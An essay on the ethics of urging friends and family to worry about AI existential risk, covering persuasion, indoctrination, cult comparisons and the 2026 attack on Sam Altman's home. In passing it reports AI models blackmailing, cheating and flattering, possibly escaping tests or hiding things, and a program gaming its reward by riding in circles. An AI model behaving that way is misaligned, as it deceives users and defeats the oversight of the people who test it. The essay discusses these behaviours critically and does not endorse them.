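Friends listen to each other differently than strangers do. Sarah Stroud, in *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006), and Simon Keller, in *Friendship and Belief* (2004), argued that a good friend is partial in belief as well as in action. Stroud thought that when we hear a damaging story about a friend, we ought to look harder for an innocent explanation than a neutral observer would. In Keller's example, a man's friend is about to read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually mediocre, and he ought to be inclined to expect hers to be better. Both accepted that friendship can therefore conflict with the ordinary standards for weighing evidence. Other philosophers deny that friendship requires anyone to depart from those standards.

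If Stroud and Keller are right, an advocate's friend will listen favourably to her argument before she has given him any reason to. He will read an article that he would delete if a stranger sent it, look for the best version of what she says, and be slow to think that someone has misled her. He would do the same if her worry were unfounded, such as a fear of vaccines.

Neither philosopher's view requires him to agree with her. Both were writing about what we believe about our friends, so at most he ought to believe that she is sincere and has thought hard. But it isn't easy to tell a friend, "You're careful and intelligent, and you're completely wrong about the end of the world." Some listeners will drift towards agreeing because it is more comfortable.

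Some of his trust is well founded. If she has shown good judgement for twenty years, he would be foolish to ignore that evidence. He could ask himself how seriously he would take the same argument from an equally sensible colleague whom he didn't much like. She can help by naming people she respects who disagree with her. In return for his trust, she owes him a favourable hearing, and should look for good reasons behind his doubts before deciding that he is in denial.

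### The listener who can't find the flaw

A friend may listen carefully, find nothing wrong with an advocate's argument, and still not believe it. This can look like stubbornness to the advocate, but Scott Alexander defended it in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay he later reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex. One of Alexander's own friends had complained that people lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander nodded, but realised some hours later that acquiring this skill would be a terrible idea. He reckoned that he could out-argue most people without much education. If they believed every argument they couldn't answer, they would believe whatever the last clever person had told them. The same thing had happened to him with books of alternative ancient history, which convinced him one after another although they contradicted each other.

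A hypothetical example shows when such a refusal makes sense. Suppose the listener starts out thinking the claim has a 5% chance of being true. A skilled advocate could produce an argument he can't answer nine times out of ten if the claim is true, and six times out of ten if it is false. Hearing such an argument should then raise his estimate only to about 7%. If she could do this for a false claim just one time in ten, his estimate should rise to about 32%. So his update should depend on how often someone with a false view could also have stumped him. This would probably happen often when the subject is the distant future of a technology he has never studied.

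This defence has limits. Alexander could defer to historians, who largely agree that the alternative histories are nonsense, but AI researchers have no such agreement about existential risk. A listener can reasonably refuse to raise his estimate of the risk from 5% to 50% over dinner, but he has no similar excuse for putting it at zero. What the advocate wants from him also matters. If the argument turns out to be wrong, he will have lost ten minutes by emailing a politician, but he could have lost years by giving up his job.

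On LessWrong, one commenter guessed that most people who deny any risk from AI have an irrational motive, perhaps an unconscious one. Another replied by describing an open-minded philosophy professor who had many doubts and took the idea only somewhat seriously. The second commenter found his caution understandable, since students and colleagues had been trying to convince him of strange things for years. This reply seems right. An advocate who explains away a friend's doubts is managing him instead of arguing with him, which is what Galley dislikes in David's treatment of the waitress.

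### Explaining and persuading

Participants in the same LessWrong discussion argued about whether an advocate can explain the danger without trying to persuade anyone. One suggested asking questions that prompt the other person to think concretely about the situation, instead of trying to persuade them. A critic replied that this should fail with a rational listener, who would see the purpose of the questions and be just as sceptical. The critic cited epistemic learned helplessness and added that most people would be correct to refuse to believe in AI risk "no matter what you say". Someone else objected that persuasion "plays games with thinking of its targets", while a person who explains can give others something to think about without trying to defeat them. The two would still differ even if a listener needed to be equally wary of both.

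The critic is right that listeners can't see what a speaker intends, but the speaker usually knows. She could ask herself whether she would mention a true fact that was likely to make her friend less worried. She is explaining if she would, and trying to control what he concludes if she would keep it back. Her questions are honest if she would be interested in an answer she didn't expect. If she has already decided what he should conclude and pretends that she hasn't, she is persuading him and hiding it, which is worse than arguing openly.

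Terry Price, a philosopher whose view Galley discusses, similarly contrasts persuasion with teaching. A teacher gives students a chance to learn without pushing a conclusion, while a persuader wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion, and he may accept it only because he defers to her. Galley answers that a persuader who gets only deference has failed, since she wanted the listener to see the force of the reasons for himself. Persuasion becomes a problem when she leaves him no room to reply, for example by telling him to stop arguing and think about what she has said.

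Even the sceptics who argued about AI risk for eight weeks could name evidence that would shift their views, so "no matter what you say" is an overstatement. A listener who distrusts a chain of argument about the goals of future machines can still look up whether a particular model broke out of a test.

### Five conversations with Tom

In a hypothetical case, Nadia thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2040. Her old friend Tom, a geography teacher, hasn't thought much about it. Over one autumn, she raises the subject with him in five ways.

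| What Nadia does | Who would object here first, and why |
|---|---|
| Tom asks over a drink why she looks so tired. She tells him what she fears and why, and mentions that most of her colleagues think 20% is too high. | Nobody. He asked, and she included a fact that counts against her. |
| The next morning she sends him six articles. He obviously hasn't thought about this, she writes, so she has done it for him. | Tsai, because she distrusts his judgement, tells him so, and does his thinking before he has begun. |
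| Tom replies that he would rather leave the subject alone. A week later she politely offers one more reason and asks what he makes of it. | Harter, because Tom has said no, even though she is now respectful and ready to listen. |
| Tom is about to accept a post at a school in Kenya. She urges him to turn it down for a job in AI policy, which she says he would find far more meaningful. | Akhlaghi, because she is trying to prevent a transformative choice and claims to know how the alternative would feel for him. |
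| She invites him to dinner "to catch up". She has arranged for a recruiter to be there, and doesn't mention it. | *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, because she deceives him about her purpose. |

The polite message after Tom has said no is the hardest case to judge. Plenty of friends would forgive one more attempt, especially from someone who thinks their life is in danger. But he already knows what she fears, so she can't claim to be warning him, and a second polite message would be harder to excuse. The morning after the drink, she could have avoided most of the trouble by deleting five of the articles and the sentence about him not having thought.

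Her friendship with Tom helps her throughout. He opens the articles because she sent them, and he comes to dinner because he is fond of her. There, she uses that fondness to bring him to a meeting he might otherwise have refused. At any point he could tell her, "I can't see what's wrong with your argument, but I'm still going to Kenya." That would be reasonable, as long as he didn't think it showed there was no danger.

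Suppose instead that Tom gets on well with the recruiter, takes the job in AI policy, and still enjoys it five years later. Marshall thinks someone who deceives another person for good enough reasons may still owe them an apology. Nadia would owe Tom one for the dinner however well the job turned out, although by then he might choose to laugh about it.

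## Indoctrination, evangelism and the charge of a cult

Tom's sister might describe that dinner differently. Five years ago her brother taught geography. He now shares a house with two colleagues from AI policy, spends Wednesday evenings at a reading group on superintelligence, and uses words she has to look up. She thinks Nadia and her friends have indoctrinated him, while Tom thinks he read the arguments and found them convincing. His way of life doesn't show who is right, because people who train as nurses also change their friends and vocabulary.

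### Four criteria

One definition of indoctrination is getting someone to hold a belief in a way that leaves them unable or unwilling to weigh evidence against it. Philosophers of education argued over the word through the 1960s and 1970s. They mostly located the wrong in the teacher's method, the content of the lesson, the teacher's intention, or the outcome for the pupil, but none of these accounts is adequate on its own.

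Indoctrination is hard to define by method alone. If it means instilling a belief by drill, reward or repetition instead of giving reasons, then it includes having children chant their times tables, which does them no harm. The definition also misses the teacher who uses only good arguments but makes sure that his pupils never hear the ones against his side.

Antony Flew defined indoctrination by its content, as the teaching of doctrines, roughly beliefs that are false or that nobody knows to be true. Yet a teacher could indoctrinate pupils with a truth by leaving them so attached to the theory of evolution that they refuse to hear a question about it. A teacher could also explain the doctrine of the Trinity without indoctrinating the class, if the pupils were left entirely free to reject it.

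Ivan Snook's *Indoctrination and Education* (1972) defines indoctrination as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. This excludes a teacher who grew up never questioning the ruling party's version of history and sincerely wants his class to think for themselves, but leaves them as closed-minded as he is. It also covers a propagandist who fails to convince any of his pupils.

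The remaining test for indoctrination is its outcome, but people can become closed-minded without being indoctrinated. A proud man might take an even-handed course, pick a side in the second week and never listen to the other again, even though his teacher did nothing to close his mind.

The definition above combines the outcome with how it came about, so the proud man isn't a victim of indoctrination and the loyal teacher's pupils are. Intention then affects how much we blame the teacher. Content is a reason for extra care, since nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. (Nobody knows that it won't, either, so a father who brings up his children to laugh at the idea needs the same care.)

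### Articles, reading groups and a new circle

| | What does the persuading | Who intends it | What could close the listener's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend sends articles | Arguments that the friend has chosen | The friend | Never meeting a good reply |
| The listener joins a reading group | Arguments, and the example of likeable people who accept them | Usually the organiser | A one-sided reading list and a wish to fit in |
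| The listener moves into a circle where everyone agrees | Mostly the company | Often nobody | Doubt may cost friends, a room or a job |

Sending articles is the easiest to defend, because the reader is alone and can look up the other side in a minute. A reading group is harder to judge. If it spends seven weeks on writers who are worried about AI, gives the sceptics half an evening and ends with a session on changing career, its method should bother the organiser, even if every text is honest. She could ask a sceptic to lead a meeting.

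The new social circle worries people least, because nobody is teaching anything, but it probably does the most to make people closed-minded. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 article for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan points out that you can get someone to believe nonsense by introducing them to four people who already believe it and keeping them away from critics, so that everyone seems to agree. This can happen by accident, as when colleagues share a house to save on rent.

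Agreement among friends can mislead when their beliefs come from the same source. As a rough illustration, suppose Tom starts out giving a claim a 5% chance, and a sensible person is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. If five friends accepted it independently, their agreement should raise his estimate to about 63%. If all five took it from the same book, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence and should raise his estimate to only about 10%. In a house full of people who met through the same reading group, Tom is closer to the second case.

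### The comparison with evangelism

Listeners with no religion often hear the case for AI risk as preaching. One LessWrong commenter, who believes in the risk, drew the comparison more fully than most critics do. The advocate thinks that everyone on earth is in imminent danger from immensely powerful forces that nobody can see, because the AI doesn't exist yet. To avert the danger, she has to convert the people she talks to. Once someone takes the belief seriously, it "warps your entire value system around it". The commenter added that the movement also has its central texts, its institutions and its substitutes for religious holidays. If an evangelist tried to convert you every time you met, you would probably be sympathetic without taking his worldview seriously, but your kindness would eventually wear thin.

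This explains the listener's irritation very well, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. A doctor who warned about smoking at every party in 1955 would have been just as irritating, even though the warning was correct.

Like apocalyptic preachers, some advocates expect disaster within a few years. They often give dates, but a date is only a test if the advocate says beforehand what she will conclude if nothing happens. The preacher William Miller gave dates too, and his followers expected Christ's return on 22 October 1844. When Christ didn't come, some of them decided that the date had marked an event in heaven.

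The comparison to unseen forces is weaker. Anyone can try today's models, and outsiders can examine incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. But they can't examine a superintelligence, so the last and most important step of the argument still rests on reasoning about something nobody has observed. The commenter also described the advocate as worrying about people's immortal souls, meaning their minds after a technological transformation. The man who wrote the original post said this fitted his older views. Now that his timelines are shorter, he worries mainly about whether he, his loved ones and eight billion other people will live into the 2030s and 2040s.

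Evangelism and advocacy about AI risk differ in their need for converts more than the commenter allows. In much of evangelical Christianity, the convert gains because his faith saves him. Believing in AI risk doesn't make a brother any safer. The advocate needs his vote or his labour, which makes her more like a party canvasser than a missionary, and she doesn't need to persuade everybody. But she lacks the missionary's best defence, that he has come for the listener's own sake.

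Not everyone who holds the belief reorders all their values because of it. Plenty of people put the risk at 5%, give some money and carry on with their lives. Others have organised everything around it, and the comparison is fair for them.

Expert disagreement also distinguishes AI risk advocacy from religion, though less clearly than advocates might like. Worried and unworried AI researchers work in the same departments, and published surveys show how far apart their views are. Few churches would publish a survey showing that most of their theologians doubted a central doctrine. But the disagreement also means that experts cannot settle the matter for listeners, who have to decide whom to trust, much as they would with religion.

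The commenter advised advocates to stop pushing, argue for background assumptions before the conclusion, and share the emotions behind the belief instead of the logic. Sharing emotions would make an advocate more pleasant company, but it would hardly make her less like an evangelist, because evangelists do the same when they give testimony.

The original poster offered a more useful exercise by imagining himself in his friends' position. In his example, a devout friend fears that a sibling in a same-sex relationship will burn in hell, and asks him for advice that assumes this is true. He thought he would find it very hard not to be condescending, so he didn't much blame his own friends for condescending to him.

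### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

A better-developed version of the religious charge concerns how the case for AI risk is argued. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports its thesis with parables and fiction instead of evidence. They have an obvious interest in whether the book is right, because their critics, as they mention at the start, expect Mechanize's work to destroy the world.

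They don't ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists, which they agree would be unreasonable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should make predictions about the AI systems we already have.
2. Millions of people use these systems every day, and hardly anyone catches them plotting to kill everyone.
3. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour reveals little about a model's real goals, because companies trained it to seem friendly.
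4. If friendly behaviour doesn't count against the theory and bad behaviour counts for it, no observation of present systems could refute it.

They compare the third step to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office plans to poison everybody. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, which they find poor evidence of alien goals because humans behave the same way. They also think that companies can keep finding and fixing problems, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

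Barnett and colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science". They use "theology" to mean lengthy reasoning about ideal and immensely powerful beings that relies on allegory for explanation and ends in a final judgement. Belief in a flat earth is wrong but not theological, because people base it on something they observe. Barnett and colleagues also warn that calling Yudkowsky and Soares religious leaders is an easy way to dismiss them unfairly.

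The replies vary in quality. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that the dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce a small version of it in a laboratory, critics call it a toy. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers Barnett and colleagues almost line by line. S.K. writes that no current model could survive without people, so none would gain from destroying them. The point is sensible, but Barnett and colleagues object to this sort of explanation because it doesn't treat the lack of plotting as evidence against the danger. S.K. does better by naming behaviour that doesn't look human, such as one model's fixation on spirals.

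On LessWrong, another defender said the worried camp had correctly predicted that general AI systems able to act on their own would come soon, when most people thought this was fantasy. The defender argued that this camp now makes the same forecasts, up until the end, as optimists who also expected such systems, so the two views are equally unfalsifiable. Someone replied with the counterexample that Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the claim that he never will, but his failure to return tomorrow would not refute the claim that he will some day.

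Suppose a listener gives even odds to two views, one on which AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe every year and one on which it carries none. On the first view, the chance of getting through ten years safely is only 35%, so after ten quiet years his confidence in that view should fall from 50% to about 26%. Quiet years can therefore be evidence against a theory of doom. But if the theory puts all the danger after superintelligence arrives, and superintelligence hasn't arrived, the ten quiet years are not evidence for or against it.

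Critics have asked for intermediate predictions. One wrote that a person who predicts an asteroid strike should be able to say where in the sky to look. Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can tell that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing which corner will melt first. But people know this about ice because they have watched it melt. The predictions also need to be ones that others weren't already making. In 1998, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, researchers knew that programs could exploit their instructions before most people had heard of Yudkowsky.

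The charge seriously weakens claims of near-certainty. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system. Someone can admit she hasn't answered these questions and still put the risk at 10%, but not at 99%. S.K. adds that even a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build such a system. Fixing problems as they appear will look like a good policy until it fails, so the critics' optimism is also hard to refute in advance.

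A listener can usefully ask an advocate what could happen in the next three years that would make her less worried. If she names something, such as companies giving AI systems long, unsupervised jobs without finding that the systems hide things, her worry rests on evidence rather than faith.

### Rules for persuading people fairly

The comparison with evangelism is usually an insult, but religious people have long thought about how to evangelise decently. In *The Ethics of Evangelism* (2011), Elmer Thiessen, a Canadian philosopher and a Christian, defended proselytising but condemned much of how people do it. His criteria concern the manner of persuasion, so people can apply them even to a message they think is false, and an advocate and a sceptic might both accept them.

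Several of Thiessen's criteria would already be familiar to Nadia and Tom. He rules out physical, psychological and social coercion, and he requires truthfulness, which was missing from the dinner with the hidden recruiter. Others go further. The persuader should care about the whole person, not only about whether that person converts. An advocate could check this by asking herself when she last helped her brother with something unrelated to AI. She should also be humble about what she knows, and tolerant of people who are trying to spread the opposite view.

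Thiessen is also wary of inducements. A mission that feeds the hungry should keep the food as separate from the preaching as it can, so that nobody converts for a meal. The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be a free retreat or a paid fellowship for students who come to learn about the risk. Paying people for their time is normal, and poorer students couldn't attend otherwise. But a student whose rent depends on next term's fellowship has a reason to find the arguments convincing, so an organiser should make clear that sceptics will get the same money.

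Finally, he appeals to the golden rule. If an advocate gives her brother a book, she should be willing to read one that he chooses, in the same spirit. An advocate who loves being argued with could misuse this rule, so she has to ask how she would want to be treated if she had her brother's tastes. The LessWrong commenter similarly asked why others should be open to changing their beliefs if the advocate isn't. Somebody objected that beliefs should change because of evidence, not as a courtesy. That is right, but reading her brother's book would give the advocate evidence.

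A sceptic may still think the standard too lenient, because Thiessen wants evangelism to continue. It doesn't say how many attempts are too many, for instance, so an advocate could meet all of Thiessen's criteria and still be a nuisance.

### Checking for a cult

People use "cult" even more loosely than "indoctrination". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host guessed that we associate five to ten traits with cults, such as unusual shared beliefs and a leader people look up to. When a group has three or four of them, people start to call it "cult-y" and don't clearly distinguish it from a group that has them all.

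Worried families who look for a checklist of cult warning signs often find the BITE model. Its author, Steven Hassan, belonged to the Unification Church in the 1970s and later became a counsellor. The letters stand for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Hassan lists dozens of examples under each heading, including depriving members of sleep and teaching them that there is never a good reason to leave.

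The scholarly standing of Hassan's model is weak. Most sociologists of new religions reject the theory of mind control behind it. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a task force's report on such techniques, saying it lacked scientific rigour. Eileen Barker, who studied Hassan's old church in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), found that about nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops never joined, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its methods were irresistible. The model also has no agreed score at which a group becomes a cult, and an army or a monastery would meet many of its criteria.

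Tom's sister could still use parts of it as a list of things to notice. Some items concern facts that she can see or ask about without reading anyone's mind:

- Does he decide for himself where he lives, how he spends his money and when he sleeps?
- Does he still see old friends, and can he miss a meeting without explaining himself?
- Does he read critics, or only his own side's replies to them?
- What happened to the last person who left or changed their mind? Is Tom still in touch with them?
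- If he gave up the belief tomorrow, would he lose his job and his room as well?

Other items, such as those about jargon, fear or a sense of mission, would be unfair to him. He will probably fail them, but so would a junior doctor in an epidemic. Some fear is appropriate if AI is dangerous, and if it isn't, he may simply be mistaken.

### Groups that went wrong

Some groups on the edge of the AI safety world would have failed nearly all of these questions. Brennan, a member of the rationalist community (the people around LessWrong who try to reason better), spoke to ten people connected with the community's worst offshoots. Perhaps half a dozen small groups have held very strange beliefs. Brennan links one of them, nicknamed the Zizians, to six violent deaths. Another, Leverage Research, began with a theory of psychology and ended with some of its researchers fighting each other through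 occult rituals.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs caused much of the harm in their groups, whereas academics often treat a cult's beliefs as an excuse for controlling people. The Zizians had adopted an obscure version of decision theory under which you should always escalate when someone threatens you. Rationalists also prize "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it. This helped some of them respond early to the COVID-19 pandemic, but it makes a wrong idea much more dangerous.

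The idea of existential risk from AI contributed less directly. People who believe humanity is about to die out can find it hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist, yet many who feel this way lack the skills to work on the problem. Some apply for jobs and are rejected. Others fare worse and join any group that offers them a part in saving the world, and some spend hours a day trying to fix whatever in their minds is holding them back. Advocates should know that telling a lonely 20-year-old nothing else matters can sometimes lead to this.

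The same belief did no harm elsewhere. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, a home for promising young rationalists. On tired mornings he told himself that the whole future depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. Brennan thinks that groups did well when they had practical tasks they could fail at, and badly when they talked for ten hours at a stretch about each other's feelings. It also mattered whether members had anywhere else to go, and one interviewee judged whether a group was a cult by whether its members regularly left the house.

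Ten interviews can't show whether such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. One interviewee suspected that they aren't, and that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional". The article is also about people who moved into intense communities, mostly in and around San Francisco, so its warnings hardly apply to a relative who reads a newsletter.

For people who know someone in a group that is going wrong, Brennan advises staying in touch, having normal conversations and not making the person defend the group. Tom's sister would therefore do better to invite him to her birthday than to send him the BITE model. If she attacks his friends every time they speak, she will see less of him, and he will have one fewer person in his life who disagrees with them.

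### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Listeners who fear where the belief could lead can now point to the attack on Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail that set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors say he meant to kill Altman and was carrying a document that warned of "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives.

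The courts have not established any of this. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that in May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he also faces federal charges. His lawyer said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI and was going through a mental health crisis, and his parents said his problems had begun recently. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July the defence described his condition at the time as acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. It also isn't certain that he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a search for a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though the call may have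 been innocent.

The man charged in the attack on Sam Altman's home has only a slight known link to a campaign group. PauseAI said he had no role in it. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier, and none of his messages there explicitly called for violence, although somebody had flagged one as "ambiguous". The Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Transformer reported that people who work on AI quickly condemned the attack, while many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered it. This is some evidence against the view that the danger comes mainly from people who believe AI could cause extinction.

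Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* lists the reason he turned from talk to violence among the things that weren't known in April. No one has shown that anybody taught the accused man his beliefs or kept him from hearing the other side, and millions of people think AI could end humanity and have never attacked anyone. It would be a mistake to call this a case of indoctrination.

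Still, Transformer is right that someone who is sure everyone will die could come to see arson as the lesser evil. The reasoning is bad even on its own terms, because several companies are building these systems and a fire at one man's house wouldn't stop any of them. But a person in a psychotic episode may not check the reasoning. Brennan recommends talking openly about things, such as murder, that you shouldn't do even if you have a really good argument for doing them. An advocate can include such a warning whenever she tells someone young or unwell how bad she thinks things are. If a son stops sleeping and begins to talk about extinction and duty, his family should call a doctor before arguing with him about AI.

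### Looking indoctrinated

Suppose Tom can explain the case against his view so well that a sceptic would endorse his account. Over two years he has lowered his estimate of the risk from 30% to 15%, because companies have caught problems that he expected them to miss. One of his closest friends thinks the whole subject is silly. By the definition used here, nobody has indoctrinated Tom, even if he is wrong about AI and his housemates, his vocabulary and how he spends his Wednesdays make him look indoctrinated.

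His cousin Leah works in a bank and has never been to a meeting. Last year she watched a dozen videos about superintelligence late at night, one leading to the next, and came away certain that everyone will be dead by 2031. When someone mentions an expert who disagrees, she says the AI companies must have paid him. No group recruited her and nobody meant her any harm, but she is more likely than Tom to end up with a closed mind.

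Tom's sister can find out most of this by asking him what would change his mind and when it last changed. A well-drilled believer could recite objections without taking them seriously, so one good answer isn't proof. She will learn more over a year or two by noticing whether any news ever makes him less worried. He may ask in return what would make her more worried, and she should have an answer ready.

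## What advocacy costs a relationship

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who lectures and writes about AI risk, often gets annoyed when friends are kind to him about it. Usually a friend has asked what he has been up to. He won't make things sound better than he believes they are or pretend that his efforts have achieved much, so his answer is gloomy, and the gloomier it gets, the more compassion the friend shows. He knows this is an odd thing to resent. But he wanted to talk about AI, and the friend, who doesn't think the danger is real, tries to make him feel better instead.

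### Answering a sympathetic friend

Häggström has deliberately tried different responses and isn't happy with any of them. Changing the subject keeps the evening pleasant, but he thinks AI risk matters so much that he should discuss it at every opportunity.

Häggström has also tried ignoring a friend's sympathy and explaining what people could do about the risk. The conversation soon turns to politics, because he no longer expects technical work to be enough by itself, and the friend asks about China, Trump or market forces. Häggström thinks these questions are fair but extremely hard. A moderately clever friend who is only playing devil's advocate can therefore win the argument, and may conclude that Häggström is wasting everyone's time because he has no workable plan.

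His most direct response is that they are talking past each other, since he is worried about the world and the friend is worried about him. He might feel better if he thought about AI less, but he finds the suggestion offensive and compares it to taking up religion or opium. He adds that everyone faces the same danger, so the friend has as much reason as he does to look for a solution. At least one conversation went badly after he said this.

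The friend may feel that no answer would have been right. She asked a polite question and heard that everyone might die within a few years. She can't honestly share a fear she thinks is mistaken, but she can see that the advocate is unhappy, whether or not he is right about AI. If she asks about China, he suspects her of scoring points, even though he wanted her to discuss solutions. A LessWrong commenter told Häggström that the remark about the boat ignores the friend's belief that the boat isn't sinking. Häggström doesn't much blame his friends. He admitted that he would probably sound condescending himself if a devout friend asked him for advice about hell.

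He wants to keep these conversations pleasant and never miss a chance to convince someone, but he probably can't do both. A friend who learns that "How's work?" always leads him to try to persuade her will stop asking. He says he would much prefer to argue about whether the danger is real, and he could tell her so. If he said, "I'd rather hear why you think I'm wrong," she could answer honestly instead of comforting him. She could help by asking whether he wants to talk about AI or about how he is.

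When Häggström published his account, he asked for comments mainly from people who already accept the risk, because he expected even kind remarks from others to cause the same friction. Wanting company from people in the same position is reasonable, but if he chose his friends that way, he would lose most of the people who might tell him he was wrong.

### Loneliness

Other people who work on AI risk describe something closer to loneliness. A coach who works with them wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that several had said they couldn't talk to anyone outside the field about how the work felt. Every attempt turned into a 20-minute explanation of alignment and timelines, or else the friend immediately reassured them that somebody must have it under control. This bothered them more than whether their friends agreed. Explaining the background to a therapist could use up most of a session.

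Another forum writer, a parent, has friends who feel isolated because the people around them don't take the possibility of huge upheaval seriously. Some feel isolated because they sympathise with both the worried and the unworried, and think everyone else has a tribe. The parent's worst fear is that their son might not reach adulthood. The parent seldom mentions this, partly because they can hardly bear to think about it and also because they don't want to upset anyone. They hadn't considered this silence harmful until somebody pointed out how unnatural it can feel.

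Staying silent can also harm a relationship. Rosenfeld was lonely before he had sent his family anything about AI, when he sat at the table with them and they didn't know what was on his mind. A friendship may become shallower even if an advocate says nothing in order to protect it.

All of this testimony comes from people who chose to post on a forum where many readers share the concern, or who had already talked to a coach. The coach, who acknowledges a professional interest in the problem, knew of no study of it and wondered about generalising from a biased sample. People who told their friends once, were listened to and then moved on to other subjects have little reason to write a post. It is also hard to tell how much of the loneliness comes from the belief rather than from long hours or a move to a new city.

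Some of the strain may come from expecting too much of friends. The forum commenter who ruined Greek Easter thought that people should cry when someone mentions that AI video models are improving. Few friends could meet that standard, even among those who worry about AI. Friends can comfort someone with a rare illness without understanding the details, though the comparison is imperfect because those friends at least believe the illness is real.

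### Shorter dinners

No published study appears to have measured how talking about AI risk affects friendships or families. The nearest evidence concerns American party politics. Chen and Rohla (2018), in *The Effect of Partisanship and Political Advertising on Close Family Ties*, used smartphone locations to measure how long people stayed at Thanksgiving dinner in 2016, a few weeks after the presidential election. They inferred where each traveller lived from the phone's location at night, and used local election results to estimate how likely the traveller and the host were to have voted differently. They compared people who lived in the same area and had travelled to the same area.

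The main analysis covered about 643,000 travellers, whose dinners lasted 257 minutes on average. Dinners between people from opposing political areas were 30 to 50 minutes shorter. The gap widened by roughly 2.6 minutes for every thousand presidential TV adverts aired where the traveller lived. Places that later got heavy advertising showed no such pattern in 2015, before the adverts ran, which suggests that politics caused at least part of the gap. When Chen and Rohla looked only at people who had visited the same place in both years, they found a similar gap of about 42 minutes, but this sample had only 1,271 travellers, so the result could have been due to chance.

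Frimer and Skitka (2020), in *Are politically diverse Thanksgiving dinners shorter than politically uniform ones?*, thought that Chen and Rohla's headline figure was too high. Chen and Rohla scored each dinner from 0, if the traveller and host had certainly voted alike, to 1, if they certainly hadn't. Their figure is the predicted difference in length between a dinner at 0 and one at 1, but hardly any real dinner was near either end, and about two-thirds scored between 0.34 and 0.54. That range covers a fifth of the scale, so across it Chen and Rohla's estimates of 22 to 56 minutes shrink to 4 to 11 minutes. Chen and Rohla replied that the ends of the scale are what matter, because any two people either voted for the same candidate or didn't. But a typical dinner has about seven guests, and many Americans don't vote, so many dinners don't fit either case.

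Frimer and Skitka also ran their own surveys, asking 579 people in 2018 and 1,146 in 2019 when they had arrived and left and what the other guests thought about politics. Neither survey gave a clear result alone. When they combined the data and controlled for other factors, politically mixed dinners were 24 minutes shorter, or about 6% of the dinner, with a plausible range of 9 to 39 minutes. Politics was the least common of the topics they asked about, and in 2018 they found no sign that mixed dinners were especially short when politics came up.

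These studies are weak evidence about disagreements over AI. Party loyalty is part of many people's identity, and they have often disliked the other party for decades, but most families aren't split into sides over AI. A guest can also leave early for a friendly reason, and neither study provides much evidence about relatives who have stopped coming. Still, the studies give some reason to doubt that one serious disagreement usually ruins a family gathering.

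People may expect these conversations to be worse than they are. In a 2019 paper described by The Journalist's Resource, Charles Dorison, Julia Minson and Todd Rogers surveyed 2,455 people and found that partisans overestimated how bad they would feel when exposed to opposing views. An advocate who has said nothing for two years because she dreads the conversation may be making the same mistake, and so may the brother who dreads hearing from her. But the finding may not carry over, because hearing that your children may die is harder than hearing an opposing view on taxes.

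### Feeling judged

Friends who think an advocate looks down on them can resent her even if she has never argued with them. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 students who ate meat for three words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more a student expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the words were, with a correlation of −0.52. The students rated vegetarians 0.32 points more moral than meat-eaters on a seven-point scale, but they expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points.

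A second study, with 255 students, tested whether thinking about this judgement caused the hostility. Half predicted how vegetarians would rate their morality before they rated vegetarians, and the other half did so afterwards. Those who made the prediction first gave vegetarians worse ratings, but only by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, vegetarians did think somewhat less of meat-eaters, but much less so than the meat-eaters expected. On a scale from −3 to 3, the meat-eaters expected a rating of −1.14, and the vegetarians gave them −0.33.

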